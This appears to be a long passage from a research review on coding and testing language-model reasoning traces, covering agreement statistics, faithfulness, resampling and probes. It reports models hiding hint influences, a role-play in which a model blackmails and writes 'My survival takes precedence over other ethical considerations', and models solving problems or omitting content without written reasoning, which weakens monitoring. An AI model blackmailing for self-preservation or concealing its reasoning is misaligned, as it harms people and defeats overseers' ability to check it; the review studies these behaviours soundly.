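The researchers concluded that R1's reasoning aligns well with the theory because all seven categories appear in its traces. But the annotators had to give every sentence one of the seven labels, so all seven were almost certain to appear. The researchers also found that implementation tends to follow planning, and took this as further alignment with human behaviour. However, they had no human transcripts coded the same way for comparison, and it is hard to imagine a readable solution in which calculations don't follow plans.

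### What a scheme has to settle

A coding scheme needs a defined unit of analysis, because the unit affects the count. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that suggests four approaches in a row. A coder could count four backtracks or one, or could count none because the model never got far enough into any approach to abandon it. Two coders' counts on 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.91. This shows that they ranked the examples similarly, but the correlation would be 1 even if one coder always counted twice as many backtracks as the other.

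The definitions also must not overlap, which is hard to achieve. Li and colleagues' guidebook defines analysis as reasoning without concrete calculation. But its list of common mistakes classifies a sentence that calculates the slope of a line as analysis, because the sentence isn't carrying out a planned procedure. Trained coders can learn such exceptions, but they couldn't infer them from the definition. Using the guidebook still raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the human labels from 59.5% of sentences to 67.6%.

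Coders should also not know which model or checkpoint a trace came from, because they may look harder for reflection where they expect it. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral codenames, such as "Omelet" for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, before passing their traces to an LLM judge. Coders will still soon learn to tell checkpoints apart by style if, for example, one constantly writes "wait" and another never does.

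Finally, a label has to correspond to what the researcher cares about. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to code whether traces about moral questions contained verification, and of what kind. Of the verification in QwQ-32B's traces, 94.8% was shallow reconsideration and 1.2% was self-correction, compared with 21.2% self-correction for Claude. A researcher who reported only whether verification was present would count QwQ-32B's shallow reconsideration as checking, even though it corrected nothing.

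### From keywords to taxonomies

The simplest way to code a trace is to search it for keywords. The keyword list for backtracking in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) includes "alternatively", "another approach" and "another way". Keyword counts are easy to run, and anyone can repeat them exactly. But a search using this list would miss the player who returned to 1, 2, 3 and 4 without saying so, and it would count it as backtracking when a model writes "another way to put this" before restating the same equation.

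An LLM judge can consider meaning. Researchers usually give it definitions of a few behaviours, such as Gandhi and colleagues' four (verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards), although one recent taxonomy has 28 elements. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors*, the judges classified individual steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agreed on about 94% of them. This shows that two models from the same company applied the definitions similarly, but they could still share a mistake that a person would spot. *BiasTrace* (2026), which examines reasoning behind biased answers, instead tested its judge against human labels and dropped two categories with poor agreement.

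Sentence-level schemes label every sentence in a trace, so they can show how much of the trace goes to each kind of step. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work on R1 to 15 models and 410,991 sentences, using GPT-5 to label the sentences. They dropped the paragraph labels and added an eighth category for stating the final answer. R1 used 19% of its tokens to explore or verify, compared with 4% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

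That difference should not be attributed to reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only imitated R1's traces used 25% of its tokens to explore or verify. Qwen3-32B used 22% with its reasoning mode on and 4% with it off.

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) applies a scheme that teachers use to classify learning objectives. Bloom's taxonomy has six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B divide each trace wherever the kind of thinking changed and label the pieces, so a piece can be half a sentence or several sentences long.

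All these schemes start from categories researchers chose in advance. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model compare traces from two models, propose features that distinguished them, and add more whenever the existing features failed to identify which model had written a trace. This revealed behaviour nobody had thought to look for, such as text-only models "visualising" a molecule by writing out its structural formula. But because the method selects features that differ between models, it can miss those they share, including habits both acquired through reinforcement learning.

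### One trace under two schemes

Here is an invented trace for the problem "A rectangle has perimeter 26 and area 40. How long are its sides?" The labels follow the published rules for the seven-category sentence scheme and Bloom's taxonomy.

| Line | Sentence scheme | Bloom's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The perimeter is 26 and the area is 40. | Read | Remember |
| The perimeter is twice the sum of the two sides. | Analyze | Remember |
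| Maybe try 8 and 5. | Explore | Apply |
| 8 times 5 is 40. | Implement | Apply |
| Wait. | Monitor | Evaluate |
| 8 plus 5 is 13, and twice 13 is 26. | Analyze | Evaluate |

Some differences don't matter much. Bloom's taxonomy groups recalling a formula with recalling the question, while the sentence scheme separates them. Bloom's also has no category for tentative suggestions, and its rules attach an introductory phrase to whatever it introduces, so "Maybe try 8 and 5" counts as the start of a calculation.

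The last two lines are a real check because they test the candidate answer against the condition the model hasn't used yet. Under Bloom's taxonomy, they form one evaluating step out of three or four. Under the sentence scheme, "Wait" is monitoring, but the arithmetic is hard to place. The guidebook's closest example, "Wait, 7/4 times 4 is 7", is coded as analysis because it is a small check within the working, but another coder could reasonably choose verification here. So the trace contains either no verification or one sentence of it, depending on the coder. The paragraph label wouldn't show which is right, because a first attempt at a problem is labeled general.

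A program that counted revision markers would find one in the trace, and a search for the backtracking keywords would find none. A reader looking for reasoning shifts would also find none, because the model keeps the same approach.

Published results conflict in a similar way on whether R1 checks its work more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from it. Under Bloom's taxonomy, 18.6% of R1's steps are evaluation, compared with 14.1% of the Qwen model's. In Li and colleagues' larger study, 10.2% of R1's tokens are verification, compared with 12.0% of the Qwen model's. The coding schemes may not be the only reason for the conflict, because the two studies also used different problems, and one counted steps while the other counted tokens.

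### Agreement beyond chance

If two people apply a coding scheme differently, its results depend on who did the coding. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a misleading measure of consistency when a behaviour is rare.

Suppose two coders each read the same 100 traces and mark the ones that contain backtracking. Each marks 9, including 5 that they both mark. They agree on those 5 and on the 87 that neither marked, so their agreement is 92%. If each had marked 9 traces at random, they would still agree on about 83.6% on average, because the probability that both mark a given trace is 0.09 × 0.09 and the probability that neither does is 0.91 × 0.91.

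Cohen's kappa measures how far coders get beyond that. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.92-0.8362}{1-0.8362}\approx 0.51$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Here kappa was only about 0.5, and when one coder marked a trace, the other also marked it only 5 times out of 9. If each had marked 50 traces, with 46 in common, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would have been 0.84.

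The same thing happens with real data. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, an LLM judge and a human agreed on 89% of traces about whether verification was present, and on 87% about whether the model had committed to a verdict early. Yet kappa was lower for verification (0.65) than for early commitment (0.71).

Published values for trace coding vary widely:

| Source | What the coders labelled | Coders compared | Kappa |
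|---|---|---|---|
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Steps, six Bloom levels | Two humans | 0.89 |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | Steps, six Bloom levels | Llama-3.3-70B and each human | 0.91–0.92 |
| Li and colleagues, 15 models | Sentences, eight categories | GPT-5 and humans | 0.83 |
| Li and colleagues, R1 only | Sentences, seven categories | GPT-4.1 and humans | 0.76 |
| *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* | Whether a trace backtracks at all | LLM judge and human | 0.71 |
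| *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* | Whether a trace contains verification | LLM judge and human | 0.65 |

The agreement figures for Bloom's taxonomy look best, but they cover only the labels. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues left segmentation out of the comparison, so any disagreement over where one step ends and the next begins doesn't lower the figures. One of the researchers separately reviewed the segmentation of 50 samples.

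Testing a coding scheme on convenient material can also make it look more reliable than it is. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) codes the links between steps, such as whether one step follows from another or repeats it. Its judge reached a kappa of 0.82 on 95 links. Only two of these were repetitions, because repetition occurs mainly in long traces, which were too expensive to annotate by hand. The validation therefore shows very little about how well the judge detects repetition.

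Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, reported much lower agreement between annotators and tried to find out why. They asked whether models reason by formal logic or by everyday interpretation. For example, standard formal logic lets you conclude from "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home, an inference most people would reject. Two annotators labelled 34 traces from a reasoning model and 34 from a related model without reasoning training as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other.

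Most disagreements were over whether a trace was formal or mixed. For the trace about the bottle, however, one annotator chose everyday reasoning and the other chose mixed. The model in that trace mentions that "P" implies "P or Q" but rejects the conclusion because incineration is a bad idea. The annotators may well have noticed the same things in the text and differed over how much logic makes a trace mixed.

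The annotators had also recorded whether each trace explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the labels from these records by rule, so that a trace with only logical language counted as formal and a trace with both logical language and everyday appeals counted as a conflict. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning model, but only to 0.19 for the other. They concluded that the reasoning model's traces contain clearer signals. The numbers are small, and they tested the new scheme on the same traces that had prompted it, but annotators do seem to agree more easily on whether something is in the text than on an overall impression.

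When coders can apply a scheme fairly well to one model's traces but hardly at all to another's, as with these two models, a difference in the results may come from the coding.

### When the judge reverses the trend

Kappa also doesn't show whether a coder's errors favour one category. GPT-4.1 had a respectable kappa of 0.76 on R1's sentences, but it often labelled analysis and implementation as verification. Based on totals from Li and colleagues' table of errors, it put 28.4% of sentences under verification, compared with the human annotators' 20.3%. BERT, a much older and smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on their human labels, had a lower kappa of 0.67. Yet it put 19.4% of sentences under verification, compared with the humans' 18.4%, because its mistakes largely cancelled out.

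A constant bias would do limited damage to a study of reinforcement learning. Let $p$ be the true share of sentences that revise an earlier step, $s$ the proportion of those that the judge detects, and $f$ the proportion of other sentences that it flags by mistake. The judge will report a share of

$$q=sp+f(1-p)$$

The judge flags a fraction $s$ of real revisions and a fraction $f$ of other sentences. If $s$ and $f$ stay the same while training changes the true share of revisions from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the reported share changes by $(s-f)(p_2-p_1)$. This is smaller than the true change but has the same sign, as long as $s > f$. If $s$ and $f$ change during training, the reported share can rise while the true share falls, or fall while it rises.

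Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Inherited, Not Invented*, a study of zero-RL on OLMo-3, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge which sentences revised an earlier step, and gpt-oss-20b as a second judge for comparison. Ten annotators with PhD-level training then labelled 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint, without seeing any suggested labels.

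| Coder | Revisions, base model | Revisions, late checkpoint | Kappa with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 1.3% | 15.9% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% | 0.71 |

Reinforcement learning halved the rate of revision according to the first judge's figures, but multiplied it by twelve according to the panel's. The two judges' kappas are close, and both count as substantial agreement by a common convention, so nobody could have told from kappa alone which judge's figures showed the trend in the wrong direction.

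By this formula, the first judge must have wrongly flagged about a quarter of the base model's ordinary sentences to report 26.0% when the true share was 1.3%. At the same error rate, false alarms alone would have produced 21% at the late checkpoint, but the judge reported only 12.9%. Its false alarm rate must therefore have fallen as the model trained. The reason isn't clear, but the text had changed a good deal. For instance, sentences beginning with "wait" had shrunk from about twelve words to six.

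A judge can have a decent kappa and still get the direction of a change wrong. In a made-up example, 100 sentences from the start of training contain 10 real revisions, and 100 from the end contain 20. At the start, the judge flags all 10 and wrongly flags 15 other sentences, for a total of 25. At the end, it flags 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags 1 other, for a total of 15. The true rate has doubled, but the reported rate has fallen by two-fifths. Over all 200 sentences, the judge is right 89% of the time, and kappa is 0.62.

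The audit is stronger evidence that the first judge was unreliable than that there was a twelvefold rise. Revisions are rare, so Kou and colleagues sampled different types of sentence separately and weighted the results by how common each type was. A single label on a common type of sentence can therefore change the totals a lot, and the 95% interval for the panel's 15.9% runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel also settled each label by discussion, so there is no measure of how well the experts would have agreed if they had coded independently.

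The first judge did worse in two other audits, so a kappa from one sample may not hold for another. On 59 other sentences, its kappa was 0.19. Revisions were rare there too, which lowers kappa, and Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to rarity, was 0.79. On 40 passages where revisions were common, kappa was 0.30 and AC1 was only 0.34, so rarity doesn't explain the low agreement. The judge found only 27% of the revisions that the panel identified.

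Before the 60-sentence audit, Kou and colleagues decided to move their results on revision rates out of the main text if a judge failed, and one did. Their main conclusions avoid this problem because they rest on counts of the word "wait" and other measures that need no judge, but counting "wait" measures the use of a word rather than a behaviour.

To measure the behaviour, researchers can compare the judge with human coders separately at each checkpoint, and report missed revisions and false alarms instead of a single kappa. Sixty sentences are too few for this, because if 1.3% of the base model's sentences are revisions, a random sample of that size will contain fewer than one on average. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 25% to within five percentage points takes roughly 300 sentences without revisions from each checkpoint. Estimating how many revisions the judge misses in the base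 model's output would require searching thousands of sentences.

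## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A passage that every coder labels a self-check may still have no effect on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a reasoning model working on a competition geometry problem. The model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and announced another check. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Any sensible coding scheme would give both passages the same label. The researchers restarted the model many times from just before and just after each passage to measure how the passage changed the probability that the model would reach its eventual answer. The earlier passage didn't change that probability, but the later one exposed a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

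A step in a trace can relate to the answer in three ways. Suppose a model multiplies 23 by 12 and writes 23 × 10 = 230, 23 × 2 = 46, 230 + 46 = 276. If it gets 276 by adding the two products, the text describes the computation, and researchers call the trace faithful. Alternatively, the model may have had 276 before it wrote anything, and would have given that answer whatever the lines contained. The third possibility is that the answer depends on the text but the model never adds 230 to 46, so the text misdescribes the computation. This could happen because each token the model writes becomes part of its input and gives the network another pass through its layers. The lines might then help by allowing more computation or by prompting a memorised answer.

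One test is to change 46 to 56 and see whether the answer becomes 286. If it does, the model used the number. If the answer stays at 276, the line may have had no effect, or the model may have noticed and corrected the mistake. Many experiments on traces have a similar ambiguity.

### Traces that help without making sense

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether a trace has to be about the problem. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes, using 500,000 mazes for each model. The training text for each maze contained a record of A*, a standard search algorithm, exploring the maze square by square, followed by the path. Because A* has exact rules, a program could replay any trace a model generated and reject it at the first illegal step. The researchers then trained new models on shuffled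 traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. They later trained the models further with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

| Mazes | Training text | Accuracy | Accuracy after GRPO | Right answers with a valid trace, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Paths only | 10.0% | | |
| No loops | Correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97%, 98% |
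| No loops | Shuffled traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Random walls | Correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81%, 43% |
| Random walls | Shuffled traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

The models trained on shuffled traces did better than those trained on correct ones, although none of the traces they generated was valid. On loop-free mazes, they also did far better than a model trained on paths alone. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered, so training on a consistent kind of trace may matter more than training on correct ones.

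The GRPO results are the most directly relevant to reasoning models, because the reward depends only on the answer. On the mazes with random walls, GRPO made the model trained on correct traces much more accurate, and a larger share of its traces were invalid. However, a single illegal step makes a trace invalid, even if the trace is thousands of tokens long, so many of the invalid traces could be mostly right.

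It is also unclear what the shuffled traces do when a trained model solves a new maze. They may let the network do more computation before it answers, or they may have helped only during training. Having the model answer without a trace, or with one the researchers supply, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely consistent results when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The maze experiments show that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, but they don't show that R1's traces are meaningless, because R1 learned from an enormous amount of text in which the working does lead to the answer.

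### Causes the trace leaves out

Researchers can also test whether the trace omits something that affects the answer. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and find cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. Du and colleagues cite studies in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025).

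Reasoning models do better on this test than ordinary ones. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that when a cue influenced the answer, R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. R1's training also included substantial fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so the difference can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning.

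The result also depends on which part of the output researchers examine and how they classify it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and in none of its final answers. One automatic method classified 69.7% of the same responses as faithful, and another classified 82.6% as faithful.

A reasoning trace that doesn't mention something that influenced the answer can still help produce that answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took 40 questions on which a hint made a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first sentence of the trace, and had it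 continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the researchers pasted in more of the trace, even though it could no longer see the hint. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The word "wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so the hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider. These traces were neither fully faithful nor idle, because they helped produce the answer but didn't show where the bias came from.

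Du and colleagues left the hint in place and got a different result. They asked a small Qwen model to judge 100 personal disputes and measured whether any step in its trace changed the probability of its final verdict by more than 10 points. At least one step did so in 58% of traces without a hint, but in only 15% with one. With the hint in the prompt, the model was nearly certain to agree with it from the start, so the trace had little left to change. The two results are compatible because text that carries a bias may have no measurable effect while the source of the bias is still in the prompt.

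### Finding the steps that matter

Both teams used resampling, which means restarting a model from different points in its own trace. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues used it to compare kinds of sentence. They chose ten competition problems that the same distilled model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. For every sentence, they compared the model's final answers when it wrote that sentence with its final answers when it wrote something with a different meaning, using 100 continuations each time. Sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, changed the answers more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations.

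Calculations appeared to matter most when the researchers instead cut the trace off after each sentence and forced the model to answer immediately. One problem, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the two methods can give different results. The model first pursues 20, because each of the five digits stands for four bits. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero isn't counted. A decision to work out the number's value could lead the model to 19, but forcing an answer straight after that decision would show no benefit, because the model hasn't done the arithmetic yet. Once it has decided to do the arithmetic, it will probably do it correctly.

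The study covers only 20 traces, and the model learned its style by imitating R1. Still, the study suggests that backtracking can affect a model's answer even if the model learned to backtrack by imitation.

Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by its advantage, a quantity borrowed from reinforcement learning. If $s$ is the problem and everything written so far, and $a$ is the next step, then

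$$A(s,a)=P(\text{same final answer}\mid s,a)-P(\text{same final answer}\mid s)$$

The useful check in the geometry problem has an advantage of 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. These probabilities were estimated from 50 continuations at each step of several thousand solutions by Qwen3 models, and a step was called consequential if its advantage was clearly above 0.1 or below −0.1. For the smallest model, only about 2% of steps were consequential with reasoning mode off, and fewer with it on. In correct answers with reasoning on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the most likely to be consequential.

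The remaining 98% of steps may still be needed. A model that always writes 23 × 2 = 46 at a certain point gains nothing by this measure from writing it, because the line was coming anyway, but the model might fail if it couldn't write the line. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems, but they seem to overlook it when they compare reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, and they conclude that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But the continuations behind these figures all included the rest of the reasoning. A high probability at the start therefore means that the model can reliably reach the answer by writing, and it may still need the written steps to do so.

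Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, looked for idle steps more directly, by slightly changing the numbers in a step and asking for the answer immediately afterwards. Their True-Thinking Score averages two effects:

$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\left(|P_1-P_1'|+|P_0-P_0'|\right)$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability that the model gives its original answer when the step is intact, and $P_1'$ is the probability after the step is changed. $P_0$ and $P_0'$ are the same probabilities when the researchers have also changed the numbers in all the earlier steps. Suppose changing a step lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.40 to 0.10 when their numbers have been changed. The score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155, which reflects that the model could still use the step even though it was redundant in the original trace.

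The researchers call a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps, about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The scores do identify steps that aren't needed. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

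But this method also forces an immediate answer, so it can miss steps that matter because they shape what the model writes next. A line that proposes a new approach could score close to zero even if the rest of the solution depends on it. The percentages are therefore best read as the share of steps with little direct effect on the answer.

Editing a trace can also hide the effect of a written step. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences, such as doubts or ethical concerns, into traces from role-plays in which a model may resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on how often the model blackmailed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The model apparently ignored or overrode text that didn't fit the trace. Deleted ideas also tended to return later in the trace, which makes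 an important step look dispensable unless researchers keep removing it.

Even with those precautions, the models' statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," had very little effect on whether they chose blackmail. The sentences that formed a plan affected the decision more, even though a reader would naturally take the self-preservation statements as the motive.

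### Whether readers can tell

These experiments would be unnecessary if readers could tell from a step's wording whether it mattered. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested this on five reasoning models, using only problems that the models usually got wrong without a reasoning trace. They deleted steps one at a time, as long as the model could still reach the right answer. On average, about a fifth to a third of the steps were enough.

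They tried several ways of choosing which steps to delete first. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro read the trace and ranked the steps by importance. For all five models on both sets of problems, this left more steps than deleting in random order did. When asked to classify individual steps as removable or not, Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A small classifier that read the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processed the step) was right at least 80% of the time. The labels came from a method that also uses the model's internals, which could favour the classifier, although the researchers ran a control with other labels.

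Du and colleagues also trained models to spot consequential steps. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked highest (the top 0.5%) were consequential, compared with 8% to 16% in correct solutions. An error is apparently easier to recognise from the text than the step that made a solution work. Reading traces is therefore a poor way to find real aha moments, which are the steps in correct solutions that readers miss.

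### Checking an answer that is already there

Much of the reflection in a trace comes after the model has found an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark each candidate answer in a trace, and counted the text between consecutive candidates as a reflection. They analysed 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

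These gains are a little better than they look. If 70 of 100 first answers are right and reflection raises that to 73, it has fixed at least a tenth of the wrong answers. The method also doesn't count changes of course before the first candidate answer, when a model may do most of its useful backtracking. But the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so they weren't using reflection very selectively.

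A check that confirms an answer may still work if it would have caught a mistake, but researchers have to introduce a mistake to find out. Zhao and colleagues changed numbers in the earlier steps of a model's trace, left its correct self-check in place and asked for the answer. The model sometimes followed the check to the right answer and sometimes ignored it and gave a wrong one. In cases where it ignored the check, the researchers adjusted its activations in a direction associated with high-scoring steps. At best, this recovered the right answer about 51% of the time, which suggests that in those cases the model could have used the check but hadn't.

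Reflection in the training data may also help models in a way that has little to do with correcting mistakes. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on sets of traces cut off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens equal across sets. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Although the models had learned to reflect, 3.75 points of that gain came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

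### Taking away "wait"

In a cruder experiment, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing words that introduce reflection: "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check" and about a dozen others. Their paper, *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, also tests a prompt meant to make the models skip the reasoning, with a smaller token limit. The table gives accuracy on AIME.

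| Model | Test | Normal | Words banned | Reasoning discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 40.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 34.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 20.0% |

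Banning the words made no clear difference to accuracy, but it shortened the responses by 14% to 31%. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so with five attempts at each, a difference of two percentage points is three answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result from penalising eight such words. It also reports that inserting a single "wait" made further uses of the word much more likely over the next 20 positions, so a high count may partly reflect the word's tendency to repeat once it appears.

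The models still checked their work when the words were banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B discarded a false solution and substituted its answer back into both original equations without using any of the banned words, and it no longer derived the same algebra five times. Discouraging reasoning entirely hurt performance far more, although the smaller token limit may have contributed. The trace as a whole clearly helps these models reach the answer, even if the word "wait" often doesn't.

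Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by distillation, lost more accuracy under the ban: over 5 points on AIME 2024 and over 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, which may have tied the models' reasoning to the wording they copied. But the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the one trained with reinforcement learning had 32 billion, so size could also explain the difference.

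### When the model has already settled

If a model's activations indicate its final answer while it is still comparing the options in writing, part of the written deliberation does not help produce the answer. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, tested for this in R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Its researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which of four options the model would choose. They compared the probes with a language model that read the reasoning text up to the same point and reported whether the text had reached an answer.

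On MMLU, which mostly tests factual recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before the reader could find one in the text. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the eventual answer was above 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader improved at nearly the same rate for R1, so the written steps probably did help produce the answer.

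The researchers also looked at backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. These occurred 0.045 times per step in R1's ordinary MMLU traces, and 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. The researchers take this as evidence that such events reflect real uncertainty, and their abstract says these events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. That wording is too strong for a rate that falls by just over half. A 50-step trace in which the probe stayed confident would still contain one such event on average.

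The evidence on timing is also unclear. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common soon after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which could mean that the text described a change that had already happened. That pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the reconsiderations tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with the size of the shift and the number of steps the researchers allowed between the shift and the reconsideration.

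Some individual cases are convincing, however. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 began writing about the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer at about the same point.

### Revision without words

Models can also revise an answer without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Because its developers trained it to stop after varying numbers of passes, researchers can read off the answer it would give after each pass. Cui and Ye gave it 260 four-choice questions, each in 25 answer orders, and let it run for 30 passes.

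A backtrack meant that the model favoured one option for at least three passes in a row, later favoured another for at least three, and ended on that one. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of backtracks, the option it abandoned was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The model explored for 54% longer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

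Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a backtrack. This must be a relative figure, probably comparing 52% with about 39%. Backtracks ended on the correct answer 52% of the time, so a gap of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18%, which is worse than guessing. The difference doesn't prove that backtracking improved accuracy, because the model may backtrack more on some questions than on others. The figures for abandoned answers cover only wrong options and add up to 100%, so either the model never abandoned a correct answer or the table leaves those cases out. Even so, a network can evidently favour a superficially attractive answer and then replace it with a better one without writing a word such as "wait".

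The strongest current models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

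A model may backtrack without writing it down, so a trace with no backtracking is weak evidence that the model didn't backtrack. The same problem affects comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning. If the trained model writes more checks, it may be checking more, or it may be writing down checks it used to do silently. If it writes fewer, it may have stopped checking, or it may no longer need to write the checks down.

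### People misreport their reasoning too

One reply is that people are no better at reporting how they reached an answer. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position had affected their choice when asked.

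Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles a hint test. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually brushed against a cord so that it swung, and many solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third credited the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning.

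If a model follows a hint without mentioning it, that doesn't prove that it can't reason or that it reasons differently from a person. People don't give complete accounts of what caused their answers either, so a test that required one would imply that people don't reason.

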